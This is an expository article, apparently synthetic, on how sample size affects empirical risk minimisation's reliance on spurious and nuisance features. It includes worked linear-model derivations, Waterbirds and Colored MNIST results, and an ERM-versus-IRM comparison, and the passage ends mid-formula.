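# How sample size affects a trained model's reliance on noisy and spurious features

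## What does it mean for a model to rely on a noisy or spurious feature?

Most predictive models in machine learning come from empirical risk minimisation (ERM): collect examples with known answers, then choose the parameters that give the lowest average loss on them. With n examples, each consisting of an input x_i and a label y_i, and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is, ERM picks the parameters w that minimise

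(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i).

This average does not distinguish an input that predicts the label for a lasting reason from one that merely accompanies it in the sample. The method assumes that future data follow the training distribution, and as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, it exploits every correlation in the pooled sample. A model can therefore put weight on inputs that are mostly noise, or whose correlation with the label does not hold in later data. How much weight it puts on them depends partly on n, and a larger n does not always reduce it.

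### Birds and backgrounds

A standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They placed photographs of birds against backgrounds from a second collection, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land.

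The bird's shape is a core feature, because its relation to the label is the same in training and at test time. The background is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in training but not when a test photograph shows ducks on a lawn. Details such as the camera sensor's grain in one corner are nuisance coordinates, which have nothing to do with the label even in training. A nuisance coordinate can match the label only by chance, but an image has so many of them that, among 56 photographs, at least one coordinate probably will.

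*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this split. Given the label, the core part of the input has the same distribution in training and test data, while the spurious part does not. On this definition, a feature is spurious only relative to a particular test distribution. If water backgrounds still accompany waterbirds wherever the model is used, relying on the water does no harm. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, instead define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. That definition does not fit well with a background that predicts the label most of the time. The relative definition is more useful here.

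A "coordinate" can be a pixel or one of the numbers that a neural network computes from an image before its last, linear step. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study a linear model on top of a pretrained network. Much of the theory concerns linear models because they can describe this last step.

### Notation

An input x has d coordinates. The core coordinates are x_c, the spurious ones are x_s, and all non-core coordinates, both spurious and nuisance, are x_N. The model's weights on these are w_c, w_s and w_N.

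In classification, the label y and the spurious attribute a (water or land) are each +1 or −1. The usual test bed is a synthetic data model from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). Its core feature equals y plus noise of variance σ_c², its spurious feature equals a plus noise of variance σ_s², and its remaining coordinates are pure noise. The majority fraction p_maj is the share of training examples with a = y, and the rest are the minority. When some training labels are wrong, η is the fraction flipped.

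For regression the label is a number,

y = β·x_c + ε,

where β holds the true weights on the core and ε is label noise with mean zero and variance σ².

Two Greek letters change meaning from paper to paper.

- **λ** is a penalty on large weights in Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, use it for that penalty and, with a subscript, for the variances of the data along its main directions. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) it is the strength of the spurious correlation.
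- **γ** marks the point at which an example counts as memorised in the synthetic model of Sagawa and colleagues, and the scale of the spurious feature in that of Holstege and colleagues. In Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, it measures how squarely a shift in the data opposes the model's nuisance weights. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) it is a setting of the dataset.

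The majority fraction, p_maj, measures how strongly a and y are correlated. With balanced labels, their correlation is 2p_maj − 1, so a majority fraction of 0.9 means a correlation of 0.8.

### What a weight outside the core costs

Suppose a regression model predicts w_c·x_c + w_N·x_N. Its error on one test example is

(w_c − β)·x_c + w_N·x_N − ε.

Now square this and average over the test data. Assume that at test time the non-core coordinates are independent of the core, that the core has mean zero, and that ε is independent of both. Every cross term then contains a factor that averages to zero, and the mean squared error splits into separate pieces:

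σ² + (w_c − β)ᵀΣ_c(w_c − β) + (w_N·ν)² + w_NᵀΣ′w_N.

Here Σ_c is the covariance of the core, and ν and Σ′ are the mean and covariance of the non-core coordinates, all at test time. No model can avoid the σ² term, and the next term is the error from wrong weights on the core. The last two terms are the error from w_N. They appear because the average square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. Tang and colleagues write the excess error more generally, as a quadratic form in the difference between learned and true weights. Their expression reduces to this one under the independence assumption because the true weights outside the core are zero.

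If a model gives a coordinate a weight of 0.1, and that coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 in the test data, it adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01 to the test error. If the coordinate instead has mean 3 and variance 25, the mean adds (0.1 × 3)² = 0.09 and the variance adds 0.1² × 25 = 0.25, for a total of 0.34. The error from this coordinate is 34 times as large, even though the model is unchanged.

Small weights on many coordinates can be worse. If a hundred uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 each have a weight of 0.1, the variance piece is 1. If every mean also moves by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign, then w_N·ν = 10 and the mean piece is 100. If the means move in random directions instead, the mean piece averages only 1. Sanyal and colleagues found the same sensitivity to direction in simulated classification with shifts to only the nuisance coordinates. As the shift lined up against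 the weights, accuracy fell sharply for models trained on labels with errors but barely changed for those trained on clean labels.

The formula depends on the independence assumption. If birds at test time still tend to appear on their usual backgrounds, or tend to appear on the opposite ones, the formula needs another term, 2(w_c − β)ᵀC w_N, where C is the covariance between core and non-core coordinates. This term can be positive or negative. In training it is often negative, which is why a model with too little weight on the bird can reduce its error by putting some weight on the water.

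Reliance on a coordinate, then, is its effect on the model's output, and a weight means little until one knows how widely the coordinate varies. Reliance is *material* when it raises error under the shift considered by more than a stated tolerance. In the regression case that means

(w_N·ν)² + w_NᵀΣ′w_N > tolerance.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the weight of 0.1 is immaterial in the mild case above but material in the severe one, where any weight beyond about 0.04 would be too much. A model that puts weight on a spurious feature can therefore lose almost no performance on a new distribution. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* goes too far in describing a collapse in performance as inevitable once the shortcuts vanish.

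Classification needs a different measure because only the sign of the model's score determines the predicted class. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use the margin, which is the score multiplied by the true label. If the background takes the values ±1 and w_s is positive, flipping the background from agreeing with the label to disagreeing with it lowers the margin by 2w_s. An example with margin 1 before the flip is therefore misclassified once w_s exceeds one half. The usual summary is worst-group error, the highest error among the four combinations of label and background. It is useful because overall error cannot exceed it, whatever the proportions of the four groups in the test data.

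### Why ordinary test error can miss it

Most people check in-distribution error, which is measured on new data from the training distribution. Reliance on a noisy or spurious feature can be hard to detect this way because it may increase the error only slightly. Suppose label noise has variance 1 and the weight on such a feature adds 0.01 to the mean squared error. With 20,000 test examples, the standard error of the measured mean squared error is also about 0.01, so the increase is hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

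A more awkward possibility is that reliance lowers in-distribution error. Take the synthetic classification model without its pure-noise coordinates, set both noise variances to 0.25, and compare a classifier that uses only the core with one that adds half as much weight on the spurious feature. The error rates follow directly from the normal distribution:

| Weight on core / spurious feature | Majority error | Minority error | Average at p_maj = 0.95 | Average if backgrounds are random |
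|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 / 0.5 | 0.4% | 18.6% | 1.3% | 9.5% |

Anyone who compared these two models by average error on held-out data from the training distribution would choose the second, whose error is almost half that of the first. But the second model's worst-group error is eight times as high.

Real networks show the same pattern. The Waterbirds model that Sagawa and colleagues trained by ERM classified 97.3% of in-distribution test images correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, and a 40% error rate in a group that size adds only about half a percentage point to the average error. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) still starts from a worst-group baseline of 57.3%. Average accuracy can even rise while worst-group accuracy falls. On CelebA, where the task is to predict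 hair colour from celebrity photographs and gender is the spurious attribute, Sagawa and colleagues put a strong penalty on large weights. ERM's average test accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, while its worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8%.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) treats this as a general defect of training pipelines. One pipeline can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. The remedy is to test models under the distribution shift of interest, which requires knowing what that shift is.

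### Three sources of reliance

**Real correlation in the training distribution.** In the regression model above, the core accounts for everything about y except pure noise, so a background correlated with y adds nothing once the core is known. If the core is noisy or incomplete, the background does add information in training, and minimising the average loss requires using it. Patil and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation of the label to them stays fixed, from regression shift, where that relation changes. Making an irrelevant coordinate noisier is a covariate shift, but if the background stops adding information, the result is a regression shift. More data of the same kind does not remove this source of reliance, because the weights settle at their population values, the ones ERM would choose with unlimited data.

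**Chance correlation in a finite sample.** Ye and colleagues list sampling noise as one origin of spurious correlations. It is the only reason a model would give weight to a feature that has no real relationship to the label. This weight normally shrinks as the sample grows, although it may not if the model fits mislabelled examples exactly.

When several models fit the sample equally well, the training method determines which one is learned. On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin solution, the one with the smallest weights that still gives every example a margin of at least 1. Holstege and colleagues show that this solution favours directions in which the data vary most. Suppose the core feature equals y and the background feature equals 5y in every training example, so either one alone would fit the data. The smallest weights that achieve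 a margin of 1 are 1/26 on the core and 5/26 on the background, so the background supplies 25/26 of the score, about 96%.

If one image with the wrong background is added, the margin has to reach 1 whether the background helps or hurts, and the smallest weights that achieve this are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the background. Nagarajan and colleagues use this four-point arrangement, with core and background each taking two values, to show that a strong correlation need not produce any reliance on the background in the max-margin classifier. Real images don't fit this result as neatly, partly because a flexible model can memorise an occasional bird with the wrong background through nuisance coordinates and keep its weight on the water. Increasing n can therefore raise or lower the reliance that comes from this third source, because new examples rule out some of the models that used to fit,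 and the one with the smallest weights among those that remain may use the background more or less.

In practice the three sources occur together. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* includes a test on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label in training. ERM's accuracy under shift rose from 69.0% with 500 training examples to 90.0% with 2,000, while the accuracy of a model that saw only grey digits rose from 82.0% to 93.0%. About half of ERM's gain therefore came from better digit recognition, which the grey model shared. The rest came from a reduction in the accuracy lost by seeing colour, from 13 points to 3. Results at two sample sizes are not enough to show which source shrank, or whether the last 3 points would disappear with more data.

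## Does ERM still use a spurious feature when data are unlimited?

ERM usually still uses a spurious feature when data are unlimited. In a model with a fixed number of coordinates, the weight that comes from chance correlation goes to zero as the number of training examples grows without limit. But the weight on a spurious feature goes to zero only if the feature adds no information about the label beyond what the core features provide, and real measurements of the core features are usually too noisy for that.

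### The weights in a two-feature model

Without its pure-noise coordinates, the synthetic model of Sagawa and colleagues has an exact solution. As before, x_c is y plus noise of variance σ_c², and x_s is a plus noise of variance σ_s². The labels are balanced, each noise term is independent of everything else, and ρ is the correlation between a and y.

With the squared loss and unlimited data, ERM minimises the expected value

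E[(y − w_c·x_c − w_s·x_s)²].

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero. Since y² and a² always equal 1 and E[ya] = ρ, this gives two equations:

(1 + σ_c²)·w_c + ρ·w_s = 1

ρ·w_c + (1 + σ_s²)·w_s = ρ.

Their solution is

w_s = ρσ_c²/D and w_c = (1 + σ_s² − ρ²)/D, with D = (1 + σ_c²)(1 + σ_s²) − ρ².

The formula for w_s contains the core noise because that noise keeps the core feature from fully explaining the label. If the model uses the core feature alone, its best weight is 1/(1 + σ_c²), and the unexplained part of the label has covariance ρσ_c²/(1 + σ_c²) with the background. If this covariance is nonzero, adding some weight on the background lowers the loss.

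So w_s is exactly zero only if the core is noise-free or the correlation is zero. (If both features equal the label exactly, D is zero and the loss does not determine the weights.) It also approaches zero as the spurious noise grows without limit. The background's effect on the output then fades too, because the variance it contributes, w_s²(1 + σ_s²), shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/σ_s². None of these expressions depends on the number of training examples.

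Suppose that ρ = 0.8, so the background agrees with the label in 90% of examples, and that both noise variances are 1. Then D = 3.36, and the weights are about 0.405 on the core and 0.238 on the background. The average margin is 0.643 on majority examples and 0.167 on minority examples, while the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.470. The error rates follow from the normal distribution:

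| Classifier | Majority error | Minority error | Average at p_maj = 0.9 | Average if backgrounds are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with unlimited data | 8.6% | 36% | 11.3% | 22.3% |
| Core alone | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

If the core noise is reduced to 0.01 and everything else stays the same, the weight on the background falls to about 0.006, the weight on the core rises to 0.986, and errors become negligible in both groups.

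How clean the core has to be depends on the competition. Dividing one weight by the other gives

w_s/w_c = ρσ_c²/(σ_s² + 1 − ρ²).

The denominator measures how poorly the background tracks the label, due to both its own noise and the examples where it disagrees with the label. If the background is noise-free and agrees with the label in 99.5% of examples, a core noise of 0.01 is no longer small relative to the denominator. The weights are then 0.67 on the core and 0.33 on the background. Almost every minority example is still classified correctly, but the average margin is 0.33 instead of 1.00, so other changes in the data can more easily cause errors.

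### Noisy measurements and noisy labels

One way for the core to be noisy is that nobody measures it well. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, analyse least squares with unlimited data in this situation. In their running example, a student's knowledge fully determines an entrance score, but the model sees only a noisy exam result and the group that the student belongs to. Group membership has no effect on the score once knowledge is known. ERM nevertheless gives it a weight of

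Δμ·σ_u²/(σ_z² + σ_u²),

where Δμ is the difference in average knowledge between the groups, σ_z² the variance of knowledge within a group, and σ_u² the variance of the exam noise. (This is the version for one subject, with a true weight of 1.) If all three equal 1, the weights are 0.5 on the exam and 0.5 on the group. Without exam noise they would be 1 and 0.

Data on more students would not change these weights. A second exam for each student would reduce the group weight to 0.33, because averaging two results halves the variance of the noise. Khani and Liang also added noise to real records of crime rates, law students' grades and school students' grades. In the datasets where the groups had different averages, the weight on group membership rose as more noise was added. If the groups' averages later become equal, this weight causes systematic errors, which shrink only as data from the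 new population make up more of the training set.

Even when the core feature is measured perfectly, ERM can still use a spurious feature if the label is noisy and the spurious feature depends on the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a cause x₁, a label y equal to x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and an effect x₂ equal to y plus noise of variance 1. The least-squares weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the effect. With σ² = 10, these are 0.09 and 0.91. The effect helps predict the label because it contains the label's noise, which the cause does not. The regression model in the previous section avoids this problem only if its label noise is unrelated to the background.

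Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, prove the same split for inputs with many coordinates. They count label noise as core noise, and the core feature's share of the weight is σ_s²/(σ_c² + σ_s²), which matches the ratio above when ρ = 1. They put the core noise in Waterbirds at 0% and the spurious noise at 5%. With those noise levels, a model trained on unlimited data with clean measurements of bird and background would put no weight on the background. The ERM model's 40% worst-group error on Waterbirds therefore probably comes from something else, such as the small number of minority images or noise in the network's representation of the bird.

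### Many weak coordinates can act as one strong feature

A model can also draw a strong signal from many coordinates that each predict the label only weakly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a classification task with one reliable coordinate and d weak ones. The reliable coordinate equals the label y with probability p, for instance 95%, and −y otherwise. Each weak coordinate equals m·y plus independent noise of variance 1, where m is small.

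When d = 10,000 and m = 0.03, a classifier that uses a single weak coordinate is right 51.2% of the time. Averaging all the weak coordinates keeps the signal at 0.03 but reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01, so the average has the correct sign in 99.9% of examples. Dividing the average by m gives y plus noise with variance 1/(dm²), which is 0.11 here. Together, the weak coordinates therefore behave like one fairly clean feature of the two-feature model.

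Least squares gives this pooled feature a weight of 0.63 and the reliable coordinate 0.33. Each weak coordinate has a weight of only about 0.002, so inspecting individual weights would probably miss the model's reliance on them. If every weak coordinate moves by 0.06 against the label at test time, a small change compared with its standard deviation of 1, the pooled signal turns from y into −y and accuracy falls from 99.6% to about 7%. The weak coordinates are spurious relative to this test distribution, although they are good predictors in training.

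Tsipras and colleagues prove that this trade-off applies to every classifier. With p = 0.95, any classifier that is right 99% of the time before such a shift is right at most 19% of the time after it. The proof concerns the distribution itself, so it holds for unlimited data. They also show that training against the worst allowed shift produces a classifier that uses only the reliable coordinate and has an accuracy of p both before and after the shift.

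The argument depends heavily on the noise being independent across coordinates. If the noise in every pair of weak coordinates had a correlation of 0.01, averaging 10,000 of them would give an accuracy of about 62%, and adding more would barely help. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so a model can gain less by combining the pixels in an image than by combining the same number of independent coordinates.

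Still, Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels weakly correlated with the label. Training on only the better-correlated pixels made the classifier more robust but less accurate. In their neural network experiments, training against small shifts in the input improved ordinary accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it when examples were plentiful. This would be expected if a model needs a large sample before it can benefit from weak features.

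### When more data lead ERM to the desired solution

Whether unlimited data are enough depends on how the spurious feature came to be correlated with the label. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compare ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed. IRM uses training data from several environments, such as photographs from different countries, and searches for a model whose output is equally well calibrated in all of them. In practice it adds a penalty to the average loss. If R_e(f) is the loss of model f in environment e, the penalty is

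Σ_e (slope of R_e(w·f) at w = 1)².

The slope is zero when rescaling the model's output would not lower the loss in that environment.

Under covariate shift, ERM reaches the desired solution as n grows if that solution is among the candidate models and the training inputs cover the same range as the test inputs. With confounded or anti-causal data, ERM generally learns the wrong weights at any n. In confounded data, a hidden factor influences both the spurious feature and the part of the label that the core doesn't explain. In anti-causal data, the label influences the spurious feature, as it does x₂ in the example of Arjovsky and colleagues.

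One exception is that ERM still finds the desired weights for a linear model if the correlations between label noise and inputs cancel when the environments are pooled. This would happen if a background helped in one environment and misled equally in another, and both contributed the same number of examples. Ahuja and colleagues show that the correlations almost never cancel in a random mixture of environments. But someone assembling a dataset can choose the mixture, so the exception matters more in practice than this result suggests.

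The sample-complexity bounds, which state how many examples are sufficient, make the difference clearer. Suppose there are |H| candidate models and the loss never exceeds L. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected training loss of the ERM solution is within t of the best candidate's once

n > (8L²/t²)·log(2|H|/δ).

For a million candidates, L = 1, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 14,000 examples. Under covariate shift, IRM needs the larger of

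(8L²/t²)·log(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/s²)·log(2/δ),

where L′ bounds the slope of the loss on any one example and s is the largest penalty allowed. With L′ = 1 and s = 0.1 the requirement is about 14,600, so neither method has a real advantage.

For confounded and anti-causal data, the ERM bound is exactly the same, but the best candidate is now a model that uses the spurious feature. More examples bring ERM closer to that model. IRM instead comes within a distance √s of the desired weights once

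n > (16L′⁴/s²)·log(2|H|/δ).

This guarantee comes from the preprint *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), whose later revision corrects an error in the proof. With the same numbers as before, it takes 28,000 examples to bring the weights within 0.32 of the target and 2.8 million to bring them within 0.1. The guarantee also requires at least two environments per input coordinate, so an input with 100 coordinates needs at least 200 environments. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains a related theorem that recovers the causal weights from a different kind of invariance, but it assumes that the model is linear and that the causal predictor has the same expected error in every environment. The example of Arjovsky and colleagues violates the second assumption, because its label noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

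### Coloured digits

Ahuja and colleagues tested the theory on variants of Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell digits below five from the rest. In the anti-causal variant, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed, 25% of the labels are flipped at random and colour is then assigned based on the resulting label. Colour agrees with that label in 90% of examples in one training environment, 80% in the other and only 10% at test time. In the confounded variant, colour depends on whether the label was flipped, so colour alone predicts almost nothing, but digit and colour together let a model guess the label. A hybrid variant mixes the two mechanisms. The covariate-shift variant has no flipped labels, and its colour correlation comes from selecting which images to keep.

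The test errors, averaged over ten runs, were as follows, with ERM first and IRM second:

| Training examples | Covariate shift | Anti-causal | Confounded | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3% / 42.8% | 78.0% / 77.1% | 65.2% / 65.6% | 65.4% / 67.0% |
| 10,000 | 15.8% / 14.8% | 74.7% / 60.4% | 66.9% / 59.3% | 62.1% / 51.5% |
| 30,000 | 9.9% / 11.2% | 69.9% / 49.6% | 67.3% / 47.0% | 60.5% / 35.0% |
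| 60,000 | 8.2% / 9.6% | 72.0% / 32.8% | 67.6% / 44.9% | 59.7% / 32.8% |

ERM's error became small only under covariate shift, the only variant in which the digit determines the label. This fits the clean-core condition from the two-feature model. With 1,000 examples, ERM still performed close to chance in this variant, which shows that a finite sample can make ERM rely heavily on a spurious feature even when that feature's population weight is zero.

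In the anti-causal variant, the ideal model for the pooled training data would use colour alone. Colour gives the right label in 85% of those examples and the digit in only 75%, so the model should follow colour whenever the two disagree. Such a model would have a test error of 90%. The ERM networks had a lower test error, perhaps because they had also fitted some individual examples, so their error understates how badly the solution for unlimited data performs. Arjovsky and colleagues' own ERM network was closer to that solution, with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test time. A network given only grey digits reached 73.0%.

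IRM improved with more data but needed a lot of it. With 5,000 examples, its error in the anti-causal variant was 74.9%, compared with 75.2% for ERM. With 60,000 examples, its error was still well above the 25% that is unavoidable because of the flipped labels, especially in the confounded variant.

In regression experiments with ten input coordinates, some of ERM's error shrank as n grew and some remained. Under covariate shift, the squared distance between ERM's weights and the desired ones fell from 0.65 with 50 examples to 0.018 with 2,000. With anti-causal data, it fell from 1.57 to 0.81 by 500 examples, but only to 0.77 by 2,000. IRM also levelled off, at 0.54, so it reduced the bias without removing it. With confounded data, both methods reached 0.07 at 2,000 examples because the confounding in that simulation happened to be weak. A bias that persists with unlimited data can therefore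 be too small to matter.

### Is it a mistake to use the spurious feature?

ERM's weights are correct in the sense that they minimise the expected loss on the distribution that produced the data. In the worked example, dropping the background would raise average in-distribution error from 11.3% to 15.9%. More generally, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that in logistic regression, if every feature is informative and none is a linear combination of the others, a classifier that leaves any of them out has a strictly higher expected loss.

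Removing a spurious feature can even increase error on data from a different distribution. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) gives conditions for this in a noise-free linear model, where the label and the spurious feature are both fixed combinations of core coordinates. If the training examples do not cover every direction in which the core coordinates can vary, the spurious feature may carry useful information about the missing directions. It helps when it relates to the label in those directions much as it does in the covered ones. This benefit occurs only with limited data, because a sample that covers every direction determines the core weights exactly.

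Keeping the background thus makes sense if its correlation with the label is expected to last. In the worked example, ERM's classifier has a lower average error than one that uses the core alone as long as the background agrees with the label in more than about 73% of test examples. Keeping the background lowers the error by 4.6 percentage points if nothing changes, but raises it by 6.5 points if backgrounds become random and by 17.5 if the correlation reverses. Worst-group error is a reason to drop the background even without a shift, since ERM's classifier already gets 36% of minority examples wrong.

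For some tasks this choice disappears as the sample grows. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that if one candidate model makes no errors in any environment, seeking zero training error is also a sensible way to find an invariant model. They suggest that photographs labelled by people come close to this, because the annotators see the same pixels as the model and mostly agree. A chest X-ray labelled with a biopsy result is different, because the image may not fully determine the diagnosis. Ahuja and colleagues cite a study in which models for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on the images' source rather than on signs of disease in the lungs. If the images do leave the diagnosis uncertain, more X-rays from the same sources would not remove that reliance.

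## How fast does reliance shrink with sample size in linear regression?

In linear regression without a penalty on large weights, the weight that a nuisance coordinate gets by chance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. A penalty shrinks this weight further, but it also moves some weight from the core to spurious features correlated with the core. More data removes this second effect only if the penalty also shrinks. This assumes that the core explains the label except for pure noise, so that the population weights outside the core are zero. If they are not zero, ERM converges to them rather than to zero.

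### Chance weights without a penalty

Stack the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and put their labels in a vector y. When n is at least d, the weights that minimise the squared error are

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w* + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

Here w* is the vector of true weights, which are β on the core and zero elsewhere, and ε is the vector of label noise. A nuisance coordinate therefore gets weight only because of label noise. Without that noise, its weight would be exactly zero once n reached d.

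To see how large the weight is, suppose that the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Take one coordinate and subtract whatever the other d − 1 coordinates can predict about it in the sample. If R is the sum of squares of what remains, the error in this coordinate's weight has variance σ²/R. Each of the other coordinates uses up one degree of freedom, so R has a chi-squared distribution with n − d + 1 degrees of freedom, and the average of 1/R is 1/(n − d − 1). Adding this up over k nuisance coordinates gives an expected squared length of

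E‖w_N‖² = σ²k/(n − d − 1).

With 100 inputs, of which 99 are nuisance coordinates, and σ² = 1, this is 1.0 at n = 200, 0.10 at n = 1,100 and 0.01 at n = 10,000. The first tenfold reduction takes only 5.5 times as much data because the value depends on how far n exceeds d, which is also why it grows without limit as n falls towards d.

Gaussian inputs are close to the best case. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the total excess error from all d weights as σ²d/(n − d − 1) for Gaussian inputs and proves that it cannot be lower than σ²d/(n − d + 1) for any input distribution. With 100 inputs and 200 examples, the Gaussian error is 1.01σ² and the lower bound is 0.99σ². The error can be much higher when the inputs are spread unevenly, so that a few examples have an outsized influence on the fit.

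The formula also works well on at least one real dataset. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used least squares to predict the birth years of 8,000 people from 4,096 internal activations of the language model Llama-2-7B for each name. They scaled the birth years to have variance 1. Fitting d weights absorbs a share d/n of the noise, so the expected training error is σ²(1 − d/n). The training error on all 8,000 names was 0.067, which implies a σ² of about 0.14. For a fit on 80% of the names, the Gaussian formulas predict a training error of 0.05 and a held-out error of 0.38, and both match the measured errors to two decimal places.

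Most of those 4,096 inputs behaved much like nuisance coordinates at this sample size. In a test on half of the data, 3,976 directions had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. If no direction were related to birth year, about 4,085 would fall in that range, so at least a hundred or so carried real information. For the great majority, any such information was too weak to detect in this sample.

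Two things make a chance weight larger than the basic formula suggests. One is low variance in the training data. Emneby and colleagues give the typical weight on a direction unrelated to the target as

σ_f/(σ_v√n),

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target and σ_v that of the direction. (They treat each direction on its own, so all of the target's variation acts as noise.) A direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 thus gets ten times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 1. This does no extra harm on the training distribution, where the small variance cancels the large weight. If the direction later varies as much as the others do, though, it adds a hundred times as much error.

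Correlation with the core also makes a spurious coordinate's chance weight more variable. The variance of that weight is inversely proportional to the variance that remains in the coordinate once the other inputs are known. If a spurious coordinate of variance 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with the core, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the variance of its chance weight is 2.8 times what it would be with no correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, it is 50 times as large. So even when the core is clean and the spurious coordinate's population weight is zero, a strong correlation can greatly increase the sample needed to bring its fitted weight close to zero.

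### How many examples a given shift requires

The cost of nuisance weights under shift is (w_N·ν)² + w_NᵀΣ′w_N, where ν and Σ′ are the mean and covariance of those coordinates at test time. For unit-variance, independent training inputs, the chance weights are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance, so the average cost over training samples is

σ²M/(n − d − 1).

M is the sum of the nuisance coordinates' mean squares at test time. To keep the average cost below a tolerance t, the sample has to satisfy

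n ≥ d + 1 + σ²M/t.

With 99 nuisance coordinates, one core coordinate, σ² = 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the required samples are:

| Nuisance coordinates at test time | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 2,100 |
| One has mean 3 and variance 25 | 2,700 |
| All means move by 1 | 4,100 |
| All have mean 3 and variance 25 | 67,000 |
| Means move along the learned weights, for the same total distance as if each moved by 1 | 198,000 |

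Guarding against a severe change in a single coordinate takes little data, because that coordinate's chance weight is small. The formula for M doesn't cover the last row, which assumes a shift chosen with knowledge of the model. A natural shift is unlikely to line up with weights that came from label noise, so the last row matters mainly if someone might choose inputs to defeat the model.

These are averages over training samples. When only one shifted coordinate matters, its squared weight exceeds the average in about 32% of samples. Keeping it below the tolerance in 95% of samples requires n − d − 1 to be about 3.8 times as large. With many coordinates of similar importance, the total varies much less from sample to sample.

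### Weak coordinates with a real coefficient

If a coordinate helps to predict the label in training, even weakly, its learned weight tends toward its training coefficient rather than zero as the sample grows. Suppose the coordinate has variance 1 and a training coefficient of 0.05, and σ² = 1. With few other inputs, the standard error of its weight is about 1/√n, which falls to 0.05 at n = 400 (or at about n = 500 with 100 inputs). The learned weight has the wrong sign in 31% of training sets at n = 100, 16% at n = 400 and 2% at n = 1,600.

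The same scale determines whether the coordinate is worth including. Its information lowers in-distribution error by 0.05² = 0.0025, while estimating its weight adds about 1/n. The two are equal at n = 400, so selecting inputs by in-distribution error favors dropping the coordinate below that sample size and keeping it above. A conventional significance test at the 5% level needs about 3,100 examples to detect the coefficient 80% of the time.

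Without a penalty, the average weight on the coordinate is 0.05 at every sample size, and the average squared weight falls from 0.0125 at n = 100 to 0.0026 at n = 10,000. As n grows, ERM gives the weight the right sign more consistently. This consistency matters when there are many such coordinates, because their small effects reliably add up only if the signs are right. Tsipras and colleagues studied this pooling of small effects with unlimited data. In a finite sample, the pooling becomes dependable only after n passes the detection scale.

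With a penalty, the average weight can itself rise with n. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights. Emneby and colleagues add λ‖w‖² to the total squared error, which gives each uncorrelated direction the weight

(sample covariance with the label)/(variance + λ/n).

With λ = 400, the weak coordinate's average weight is 0.025 at n = 400 and 0.048 at n = 10,000. The penalty has less effect as n grows, so ERM puts more weight on the weak feature.

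### Measuring systematic reliance

Chance weights and systematic weights need different measures. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, propose one that isolates the systematic part. Take a photograph of a boat on blue water, keep the water, and replace the boat with an object from an unrelated photograph, perhaps a truck. Run the model on the spliced image and compare its output with the original label. Their measure is the covariance

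C = Cov(f(x̃_c, x_s), y),

where x̃_c is the replacement core, drawn independently of everything else. If the model ignores the background, C is zero. If C is positive, the background alone pushes the output towards the label that usually accompanies it. In linear regression, C is simply the covariance between w_s·x_s and the label.

Bombari and Mondelli link C to error when core and spurious features are independent at test time. If the model's output and the noise-free label both have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error is at least

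2 − 2√(1 − C²).

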